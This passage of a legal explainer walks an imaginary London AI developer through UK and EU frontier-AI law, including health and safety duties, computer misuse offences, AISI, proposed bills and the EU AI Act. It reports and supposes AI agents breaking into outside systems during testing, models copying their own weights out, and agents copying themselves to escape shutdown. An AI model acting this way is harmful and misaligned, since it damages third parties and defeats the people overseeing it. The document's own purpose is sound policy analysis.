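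A company can avoid this law by training its model in another country. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI for using its pictures to train an image generator. Getty dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's separate claim that the finished model was an infringing copy, because the model's weights do not store the photographs. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on that point. Larkmoor trains in London, so it could not argue that its training took place abroad.

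### Using the model inside the company

Larkmoor now has a model that no customer has seen. Its staff use the model to write code and run experiments, and they test its hacking skills on practice targets in a closed network. No UK law requires Larkmoor to test for dangerous abilities, write a safety case or tell the government what it finds. But the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 does apply to Larkmoor, because it covers employers of every kind.

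Section 2 of the Act requires Larkmoor to protect its staff "so far as is reasonably practicable", the same test that nuclear operators must meet. In a data centre this mostly concerns electrical equipment, noise and heavy lifting. Section 3, which is potentially more important, requires an employer to run its business so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose people outside its workforce to risks to their health or safety.

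Courts have read section 3 broadly, applying it to cases that few people would have thought of as workplace accidents. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees, whose poorly maintained cooling system could have released Legionnaires' disease bacteria into the street. The prosecution did not have to show that anyone had breathed in the bacteria. In 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police under the same section over the operation in which officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man they had mistaken for a suicide bomber.

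On this wording, a company that trains or tests a model that could help someone spread a disease may be exposing the public to a risk. If so, it would have to prove that it had taken every reasonably practicable precaution. An inspector from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) can also issue a prohibition notice, which stops an activity that the inspector believes involves a risk of serious personal injury. On this reading, the 1974 Act already allows an inspector to halt a training run.

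No one has tested this reading in court, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Judges have held that the risk must be real rather than hypothetical, and experts disagree about how likely a frontier model is to cause mass casualties. A prosecutor could cite what developers' own staff have written. Mondaq quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. A defence lawyer would reply that this is one person's opinion, and that a criminal who misuses a model is responsible for what follows. HSE would also need specialists who could assess a model. The Act covers injury and illness, so it would not apply to an agent that only steals data.

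### If the model breaks into someone else's computer

Suppose that Larkmoor's test network turns out to have a connection to the internet, and the model gets into a hospital's computers, much as real models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. Unauthorised access is a crime under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Parliament wrote the offence with human hackers in mind, and it has three elements:

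- the accused makes a computer do something, intending to get access to a program or data;
- the access is unauthorised; and
- the accused knows at the time that it is unauthorised.

The model can't be guilty because it is not a legal person. If an engineer had told it to attack the hospital, the engineer would be guilty, just as if they had used any other hacking tool. But Larkmoor's engineers believed that the network was closed and every target was theirs. They did not know of any unauthorised access, so they probably committed no offence under section 1, even if they were careless.

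The more serious offences don't obviously fill this gap. Recklessness about causing serious damage to human welfare or national security is enough under section 3ZA, which carries a life sentence in the worst cases, but the accused must still know that the act itself was unauthorised.

The legal position may change once somebody at Larkmoor reads the logs. If an engineer sees that the model is inside a real hospital's computer systems and lets it carry on, a prosecutor could argue that the engineer knows the access is unauthorised and intends it to continue. The law is less clear if the model's written reasoning shows that it has recognised a real target but no human reads that reasoning in time. The model's recognition probably would not count as the company's knowledge, but English courts have not had to decide this.

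Larkmoor has no general duty to report the break-in to the government either. The hospital must normally tell the Information Commission if patients' data is at risk, but the 72-hour deadline runs only from when the hospital becomes aware of the breach. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let the government gather information after some incidents of this kind, but MPs were still debating it in late November, according to Miller's *Cyber security*.

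### Releasing the chatbot

Larkmoor can launch its chatbot whenever it likes. More of the general law then applies to the company, because it has customers.

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain internet services to assess and reduce the risk that users will come across illegal material, and to protect children. As passed, the Act covers search engines, services that publish pornography, and services where users can see one another's content. Larkmoor's chatbot is covered if it searches the web or lets customers build and share their own characters. The Act as passed largely did not cover a chatbot that only answers one user from its own weights.

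In early 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Ofcom, the regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X, where the images had spread, but said it could not investigate the making of illegal images on the separate Grok service because of how the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. In February the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

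Where the Act applies, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and can ask a court to have the service blocked in the UK. Companies with large revenues must notify Ofcom so that it can charge them fees. The Act's duties deal with what users see and share, and Ofcom has no general duty to find out whether a model can plan a cyberattack.

Product liability applies once somebody has been hurt. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the producer of a defective product must compensate people it injures, even if the producer took care. The Act defines a product as goods or electricity, which clearly covers a robot with faulty software. It is unclear whether the definition covers software used over the internet, so someone harmed by dangerous medical advice from Larkmoor's chatbot might not be able to claim under the Act. If they could, Larkmoor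 might use the Act's defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could be unusually helpful to AI developers, since even they can't fully explain how their models behave. The Law Commission, which advises the government on reform, began a review of product liability in 2025.

The injured person could also sue for negligence, and so could the hospital from the earlier example. Each would have to prove that Larkmoor owed them a duty of care, that its conduct fell below a reasonable standard, and that this caused their loss. There is no settled standard for testing or containing a frontier model, so the court would have to work one out from expert evidence and what other developers do.

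Releasing a model could also breach the Computer Misuse Act. Section 3A makes it an offence to supply an "article", which includes a program or electronic data, believing it is likely to be used for hacking. Larkmoor knows that some of its millions of customers will try to use its model that way. A company that removed its safeguards and advertised the model to criminals would clearly risk prosecution. The risk seems low for an ordinary release with safeguards, because security staff use a model's hacking abilities to find and repair flaws, but no reported case applies the section to a general-purpose model.

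Larkmoor would need to do more if it marketed the model for a regulated purpose. For example, software intended to diagnose disease is a medical device, so the company would have to register it with the MHRA, the medicines regulator, before selling it. This requirement depends on the purpose Larkmoor claims for the model, so the same model sold as a general assistant needs no registration, even if patients ask it about their symptoms every day.

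UK law does not require a company to get separate permission to publish a model's weights. If Larkmoor put its weights on a public website, the laws on data, copyright and computer misuse would apply as before.

### What the AI Security Institute can do

The government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its researchers test frontier models, often before release, for abilities such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. They also look for ways around a model's safeguards so the developer can fix them. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October 2026 budget gave AISI another £120 million.

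AISI is not a regulator, and no statute gives it powers over developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get access to a new model, or that anyone will act if AISI and the company disagree about whether the model is safe. Larkmoor could refuse to let AISI test its model. If it agreed and the testers found that the model would guide a beginner through an attack on a water company, they could warn Larkmoor and ministers. But they could not order Larkmoor to delay the launch, whereas ONR can order a reactor to shut down.

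Developers have reasons to cooperate. AISI has skilled testers, and it can draw on government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that companies lack. For this reason it had early access to many of the leading models, but events in autumn 2026 showed that it can easily lose that access. Anthropic did not submit its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release, according to Mondaq. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had also blocked testing bodies outside the United States from such models. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that testing had resumed, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In its announcement, carried by WAM (2026), the UK government credited work with developers and with the US government. AISI's access to American models therefore depends on the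 consent of both the company and the US government.

Narayan also advised developers, "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*), but he had no power to order them to follow this advice.

### Models trained abroad

Most of the models that people in Britain use come from companies in the United States and China, which the committee describes as beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach. That is true of training. If a company trains a model in Texas, it needs no British planning permission, it does not infringe British copyright by copying books there, and HSE can't send an inspector.

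Some UK law applies to a foreign company once its model has users or victims in Britain. The UK GDPR covers companies abroad that offer services to people in the UK or monitor their behaviour. In October 2025 a tribunal confirmed that it can cover Clearview AI, an American company that collected photographs of faces from the internet and sold its search service to foreign police forces. The Online Safety Act covers foreign services with a significant number of British users. The Computer Misuse Act can apply to an attacker abroad if the target computer is in the UK, though prosecutors would again have difficulty proving what the developer knew.

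Enforcing these laws is harder. Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to provide information. The site's lawyer said it would not pay, and 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have offices and large customers in Britain, so they would find it much harder to ignore a British regulator.

Companies could, however, release their models later in Britain, or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. She blames regulation. The figures alone don't establish the cause, and they imply that about 93% of releases reached Britain without delay under existing law.

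British law has even less power over a foreign company that publishes its model's weights. Anyone in the UK can download and run the model, and the legal duties then fall mainly on whoever uses it. A British bank that builds a customer service agent on a Chinese model must itself comply with data protection law, although it had no say in how the developer trained the model.

### Larkmoor's obligations at each step

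The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Step | Legal position | What the law requires | Who decides or enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the data centre | Permission needed | Planning permission, and separate consents for some power plants | Local council or ministers |
| Sell more than 25% of the company | Permission needed if its AI work is on the list | National security clearance for the buyer | Ministers |
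| Export listed chips, software or technology | Permission needed | Export licence | Government export licensing officials |
| Train the model | No specific duty; standing duties under general law | Data protection registration and assessment, and copyright owners' consent for protected works | Information Commission; courts |
| Train despite a high remaining risk to people's data rights | Must consult first | Wait for written advice, which may include a ban | Information Commission |
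| Use the model internally | No specific duty; standing duties under general law | Protect staff and the public from risks to health and safety (untested for frontier models) | HSE |
| The model breaks into another organisation | No general duty on the developer to report it | Possible liability; a crime only if a person had the necessary knowledge and intent (untested for autonomous agents) | Police, prosecutors and courts |
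| Let AISI test the model | Voluntary | Nothing | Larkmoor |
| Release it as a hosted service | No specific duty; standing duties under general law | Data protection, and online safety duties for the services covered; liability for harm | Information Commission, Ofcom and courts |
| Publish the weights | No specific duty | The same general law where it applies | Courts and regulators, after the event |

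## Why has the UK passed no frontier AI law, and what has been proposed?

Labour won the July 2024 general election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By December 2026, it had governed under two prime ministers without introducing a bill to do this. The detailed proposals have come from backbench MPs, peers, parliamentary committees and campaigners. The government has instead worked on voluntary standards and an international agreement.

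### Two years of postponement

Governments announce their planned laws in the King's Speech, which the monarch reads at the start of each session of Parliament. In July 2024 the King said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Computing's *King's Speech promises regulation of 'the most powerful AI technologies'* noted that there was no specific AI bill.

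That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year. Nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had agreed in 2023 to let governments test their frontier models before deployment. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) describes a bill that would hold them to that agreement. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, ministers also meant to turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which they would not run from day to day. In January 2025 the government promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to a briefing by the campaign group ControlAI.

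The law would have been modest, since a duty to submit a model for testing does not by itself let anyone block its release. Even so, the bill didn't appear. In February 2025, anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers would hold it back until at least the summer to please the Trump administration. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, said her committee had asked the science minister whether JD Vance and Elon Musk's criticism of European regulation had caused the delay. In June, The Guardian reported that ministers had postponed the bill again because they wanted a broader one that would also cover AI and copyright.

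The American explanation is plausible but rests on unnamed sources and an MP's suspicion. In public, ministers argued that the need for a law was less urgent. Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords in November 2025 that AI "is already regulated in the UK" under existing rules, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A month later, the LabourList opinion piece *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) attributed the delay to "competing priorities".

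Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* quotes Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, who wrote in September 2026 that the government wants to stay aligned with Washington partly because AISI gives Britain special access to American models. On this view, Britain might lose the cooperation it already has if it passed a law compelling American companies to cooperate. The argument looked weaker that autumn, when AISI temporarily lost early access even though Britain had passed no such law.

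A new session of Parliament began in May 2026, again without a frontier AI bill. In June an MP was still asking ministers about "the promised AI Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July. The next King's Speech is unlikely before late 2027, according to Mondaq, but a government can introduce a bill mid-session.

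### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. ControlAI drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The details here come from the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the text ControlAI published before Sobel introduced the bill.

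The draft's definition depends on a system's power to defeat the human authorities, which it lists as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police, and includes no compute threshold. Deliberately or recklessly developing such a system would be a crime, as would deploying or operating one. An individual could be imprisoned for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would normally have to order the model's weights destroyed.

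A ban defined this way has an obvious weakness, which is that nobody can be sure a model meets the definition until somebody has built it. The draft therefore also controls what it calls precursors, of three types:

- **Resources.** The main one is compute. The Home Secretary could designate suppliers, such as data centre operators, who would have to record who uses their chips, how much they use and for what purpose. Any supplier that suspected an offence would have to report it, much as banks report suspected money laundering.
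- **Skills.** The draft lists four: breaking into computers, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the model can exercise it without meaningful human direction. The Home Secretary would have to set precautions for developers, including filtering the training data.
- **Accelerants.** These are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft names one, AI that carries out AI research with material autonomy, and bans it with the same penalties as superintelligence itself.

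The ban on automated research would affect developers soonest. Under the draft, Larkmoor, the imaginary London company, could keep using its model for research if a person approved the aims and methods before each important stage. If the model started choosing the experiments itself, Larkmoor's directors could face life imprisonment.

The rules on skills may reach further than intended. A deliberate attempt to improve a listed skill counts as facilitating superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. Read literally, that could cover a security company that trains a model to find weak points in its clients' networks by breaking into them with permission. The draft also has some clear errors, such as a reference to the wrong subsection in the clause that sets the fine for ignoring the precautions.

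The draft would give the Home Secretary strong powers to stop companies' activities. A suspension notice could halt an activity if the company had probably broken the law, or was about to, and continuing might contribute to superintelligence. An emergency direction could halt an activity for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no rule, if one of its models was approaching a dangerous level of skill. But the draft contains no licensing scheme, so nobody could authorise a superintelligence, and ordinary models would need no approval.

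The bill's offences would cover only activities in the United Kingdom. A company that trained a superintelligence entirely in Texas would commit no offence, but one whose London staff designed and directed the work might, if a "substantial part" of the steps took place in the UK. The bill would therefore expose Google DeepMind to more legal risk than Anthropic. To address foreign developers, it would require ministers to seek a worldwide ban.

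More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Burnham on 11 September asking him to support the bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers did say they were "exploring" narrower action on national security risks.

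Sobel's bill has little chance without government support. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that private members' bills, which come from an MP or peer outside the government, very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. Parliament had listed Sobel's bill for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, on Friday 13 November. MPs appear not to have debated it that day, since *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate six days later as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, led that debate, which was on binding rules for the most powerful systems.

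### What two parliamentary committees want

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single AI regulator. The committee was concerned about AI's threat to human rights, which involves far more than frontier models, so such a bill might deal more with how councils use algorithms than with how companies train them.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a proposal aimed more directly at developers. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, it asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. If Mondaq is right about the timing of the next King's Speech, the bill would be introduced in late 2027 at the earliest, and a bill of this size could take another year to pass.

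The committee had invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing in October. Developers assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the committee found that each company sets its own safety threshold and decides whether its model has met it, according to the Society for Computers and Law. Former employees described commercial pressure and contracts that discourage staff from speaking out.

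The report identifies ten gaps in British law. Four concern what the authorities can find out:

- they have no statutory power to gain access to models;
- nobody independent has to verify a developer's safety claims;
- developers need not report incidents or near misses; and
- whistleblowers have too little protection.

Another four concern control over what developers do:

- the law does too little about training, testing, containment and internal use;
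- it does not require an independently scrutinised safety assessment before a company deploys a high-risk system;
- no authority can halt unsafe development or deployment; and
- there are too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as published weights.

The last two gaps are that the law does not define which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable, and that people harmed by AI lack adequate ways to get compensation.

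To fill these gaps, the committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could demand independent checks, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service already in use. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limit. Developers would have to reassess a system if its abilities, safeguards or uses changed significantly.

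These powers would cover the testing stage, where the break-ins disclosed in July 2026 began, but they would not create a licensing system. SCL describes a mandatory assessment before deployment and a regulator that may forbid deployment, but no rule that the company must wait for approval. Parliament could turn the scheme into a licensing system by adding one sentence that requires approval.

By convention, the government replies to a select committee within two months, which in this case means by about the middle of January 2027.

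### The shutdown power and the cyber bill

The government has one relevant bill before Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would update the security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. These businesses would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face larger fines for poor security, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

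The bill would require Larkmoor, as the operator of a data centre, to protect that data centre from attackers, but it does not regulate frontier models as such. If Larkmoor's model broke into a hospital's computer systems, the hospital would have to report the attack. The bill also does not currently cover government departments. After an attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline in November 2026, the government promised an amendment committing it to review whether the rules should cover government services.

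Peers tried to add an emergency shutdown power, often called a kill switch, to this bill. It would have let a minister act against a data centre or AI system that posed a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office told the BBC that the UK cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing a system elsewhere.

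That is true of a model running in Texas, but it is a poor reason to refuse a power over one running in Buckinghamshire. The same argument would count against most national safety laws, since reactors and laboratories abroad can harm Britain too. A better objection is that switching off a data centre would also cut off every hospital, bank or shop that used it, and that an agent might have copied itself to another computer by the time a minister was sure enough to give the order. An emergency power is most useful when the operator has already worked out how to isolate one system without stopping the rest, and a standing duty could require operators to do this in advance.

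### Voluntary standards and the Manchester Compact

Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that Britain would be an "honest broker" for a single set of global AI standards. His officials told the companies that the UK expected full visibility of new models and threatened legislation to get it, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. But Britain did not sign a Finnish-led declaration, supported by more than 20 countries, that called for mandatory testing before release.

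The government had softened its tone by 12 October, when Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, only advised developers to hold back unsafe systems. The same day, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The institute wanted to help the industry agree on good practice, which might later become formal technical standards.

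Seven weeks later, AISI's directors gave the prime minister a warning that seems to call for more than this. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) addressed the possibility that AI will soon do most of the work of building its successors. Their conclusion, which Burnham read out on 30 November, was that AI's abilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them, though they were "highly uncertain" (quoted in CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

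The business magazine Inc. Russia has summarised the letter's evidence. At Anthropic, Claude did most of the work in 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Much of this evidence comes from the companies' own measurements, and the directors acknowledged that shortages of chips or training data could slow progress.

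The letter also says that companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so governments could learn what the models can do long after the companies do. This is an argument for controls on internal use, but AISI's next step is to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring frontier models, being open about automated research, and managing risk.

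Burnham was speaking to the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs who question the prime minister. He proposed four guardrails for AI:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
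- AI serves the public good, in fields such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrails on reporting and independent checks resemble the committee's recommendations and could become legal duties with little change. For now they are only requests, and Burnham announced no frontier AI bill. He asked the companies to be transparent, offered them AISI's help with evaluation, and set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

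Burnham wants other countries to adopt the guardrails in a "Manchester Compact". Britain chairs the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and the group's leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He conceded that the world needs to move faster than that.

A harder problem for the compact than its date is that the G20 works by consensus, and its members include the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. President Trump told the UN in September that his country "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. Agreements between G20 leaders are also only political promises, so even if all of them signed, the compact would bind a company only where a government had written it into national law. Britain could do that for its own developers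 without waiting for a summit.

The table shows which of these proposals would bind the companies that develop frontier models.

| Proposal | Would it bind frontier developers? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Yes, through a ban, standing duties and stop powers, for work in the UK | Government opposes it |
| AI Safety and Security Bill | Yes, through standing duties and stop powers | Committee recommendation; no bill |
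| Wide-ranging AI bill and single regulator | Depends on the text | Committee recommendation; no bill |
| Emergency shutdown power | Yes, but only in an emergency | Government rejects it |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Only if they run data centres or other services it covers | Before Parliament |
| AISI's technical standards | No | Drafts due |
| Manchester Compact | Not unless national laws adopt it | Planned for November 2027 |

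### What the public thinks

The British public seems more willing than the government to let an authority stop an AI system. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two UK research bodies, reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. The institutes recruited extra people from groups that surveys often miss, such as those with low incomes or few digital skills, and weighted the answers to represent the whole population. They found that 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public. The sampling error on that figure is only a percentage point or two.

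The question's wording matters more than the sampling because it describes a product that already poses a risk of serious harm and mentions no downside to stopping it, so few people had a reason to object. The question also concerns products in use, so some of the 88% may not want a regulator to pause a training run. In the same survey, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the institutes' previous survey two years earlier. Both surveys took place before any of the break-ins of 2026.

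## What must a developer do under the EU AI Act before and after release?

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689, adopted in 2024) applies directly in all 27 member states. A company can release a frontier AI model in the EU without anyone's approval, but it must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, about its most powerful models, sometimes before it has finished training them. It must then manage those models' risks for as long as they are on the market. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to investigate developers, fine them and have a model taken off the European market.

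### Which models the Act singles out

The Act distinguishes models from systems. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and a model is the component that makes it work. A "general-purpose AI model" can competently do a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. In practice, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it. Many models far from the frontier meet that test.

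The strictest duties apply to a smaller class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models, has large effects on the EU's market or on matters such as public health and security, and can spread widely as other companies build on the model. Under *Article 51*, a model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it as equivalent to a model that does.

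The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This total includes later training as well as the main run. By outside estimates, OpenAI passed this threshold in 2023 with GPT-4, which is now well behind the frontier. The Commission can change the threshold without a new Act, and its page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as "currently under review".

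### Two weeks to notify

Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the test or the developer learns that it will. Suppose Larkmoor, the imaginary London company, plans to sell its chatbot in France. On 1 March it commits enough chips to train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It now knows the model will cross the threshold, so as the article is worded, it should notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training starts in May.

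Larkmoor can use the notification to argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the test. The argument must rest on what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). This is difficult to show in March because the model won't exist until the autumn. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. A developer whose model the Commission designated on its own initiative can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

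None of this amounts to a licensing requirement. Larkmoor can start training the day it sends the notification and release the model without ever getting a reply. The Commission decides which duties apply, so if a developer loses the argument, its model is still lawful but carries more obligations. By contrast, a nuclear operator that fails to persuade ONR at a hold point has to stop.

Section 1 of the Act's chapter on models also sets no waiting period during which the Commission could object. Larkmoor might notify the Commission six months before the launch, or after it if extra training takes a smaller model over the threshold at the last minute.

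### Duties while the model is on the market

*Article 53* sets four duties for the provider of any general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the market:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including how the company trained and tested it, and give this to the authorities when they ask;
- tell companies that build products on the model what it can and can't do;
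- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law; and
- publish a summary of the training content.

The first two duties don't apply to a model whose developer publishes the weights under a free and open licence, unless the model has systemic risk.

For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four more duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attackers.

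No official checks that the company has met these duties before it releases the model. Larkmoor keeps its documentation on file in case the Commission asks for it, whereas a drug company must send its trial data to the regulator and wait for approval.

The duty to report incidents covers only serious ones, which the Act defines as those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If an AI agent broke into a company and copied its source code, the incident might not qualify, but it probably would if the agent copied patients' records, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

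### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how thoroughly a company must test a model, or how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of this detail. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk.

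A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework setting out which risks it will accept. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each model, it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. The report covers the tests, the safeguards and why the company thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. It is due by release, but in some cases the company may deliver it up to 15 working days later if it sends an interim version. The company must also bring in independent evaluators, unless it can find nobody suitable or can show that the model is similar to one already found safe enough.

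The chapter also covers more incidents than the Act's definition does, and sets deadlines for reporting them. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company.

The model report is the nearest thing in EU law to a nuclear safety case. Signatories also promise not to go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable. But each company decides what level of risk is acceptable and whether its model meets that standard, and the AI Office does not have to approve the report it receives.

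The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the news site Arab48. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Refusing to sign does not exempt a company from the law. Under *Article 55*, a company outside the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties. Signing gives a company a recognised method, and the Commission must take its commitments into account when it sets a fine. (More than 180 organisations have signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which has nothing to do with dangerous abilities.)

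### Does the Act cover training?

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU in the course of business, even for free. Taken alone, the exclusion means the Act doesn't regulate training runs.

Other parts of the Act are hard to reconcile with that reading. The two-week deadline can fall before training ends because, as Recital 112 in the Act's introduction explains, companies allocate their computing power in advance and so can know early that a model will cross the threshold. Article 55 covers risks from "development". The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has said that the rules cover the whole life cycle.

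The definition of a provider partly reconciles these provisions. A company becomes a provider by developing a model and placing it on the market. If Larkmoor plans to sell its model in France, it should start keeping records before launch, because it will have to account for risks from the training once the model is on sale. But if it drops the plan, it can argue that it was never a provider and that the duties never applied. Even on the wider reading, the Commission gets documents about the training but has no express power to stop it.

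### Does it cover internal use?

Whether the Act applies to internal use of AI is an open question, according to *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act*, a 2025 analysis by Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour.

The Act applies to a company that puts an AI *system* into service, which includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union". For general-purpose *models*, the Act mentions only placing them on the market. A developer could therefore argue that the Act does not cover a model it never sells, even if its own staff rely on it heavily.

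Apollo Research isn't persuaded. To do useful work inside a company, a model needs an interface, tools and permissions, which make it part of a system. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to serving customers and don't affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission took much the same view in its question-and-answer page *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

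Apollo Research accepts one exemption, in Article 2(6), for models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. It reads this exemption narrowly, so a model that simulates how a fruit fly moves might qualify, but one that helps build the company's next product would not.

The argument has two weak points. First, "always" appears only in the recital, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, uses recitals to interpret a law but won't let them override its articles. Second, the argument depends on where the model and its output are used. Apollo's reading covers the unreleased model if Larkmoor's engineers in Dublin use it to write software for the company's products. But if only the London staff use it, and none of the output goes to the EU, it is hard to see how the Act would apply.

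The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its models. Article 2(8) excludes testing before release, so the research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release was probably outside the Act. The exclusion doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act's definition describes planned trials of a system for its intended purpose. A test that accidentally reaches a real company doesn't fit that definition well. Any model in the test that was already on sale in Europe was subject to Article 55. No court has ruled on these questions.

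### How the Act reaches UK and US companies

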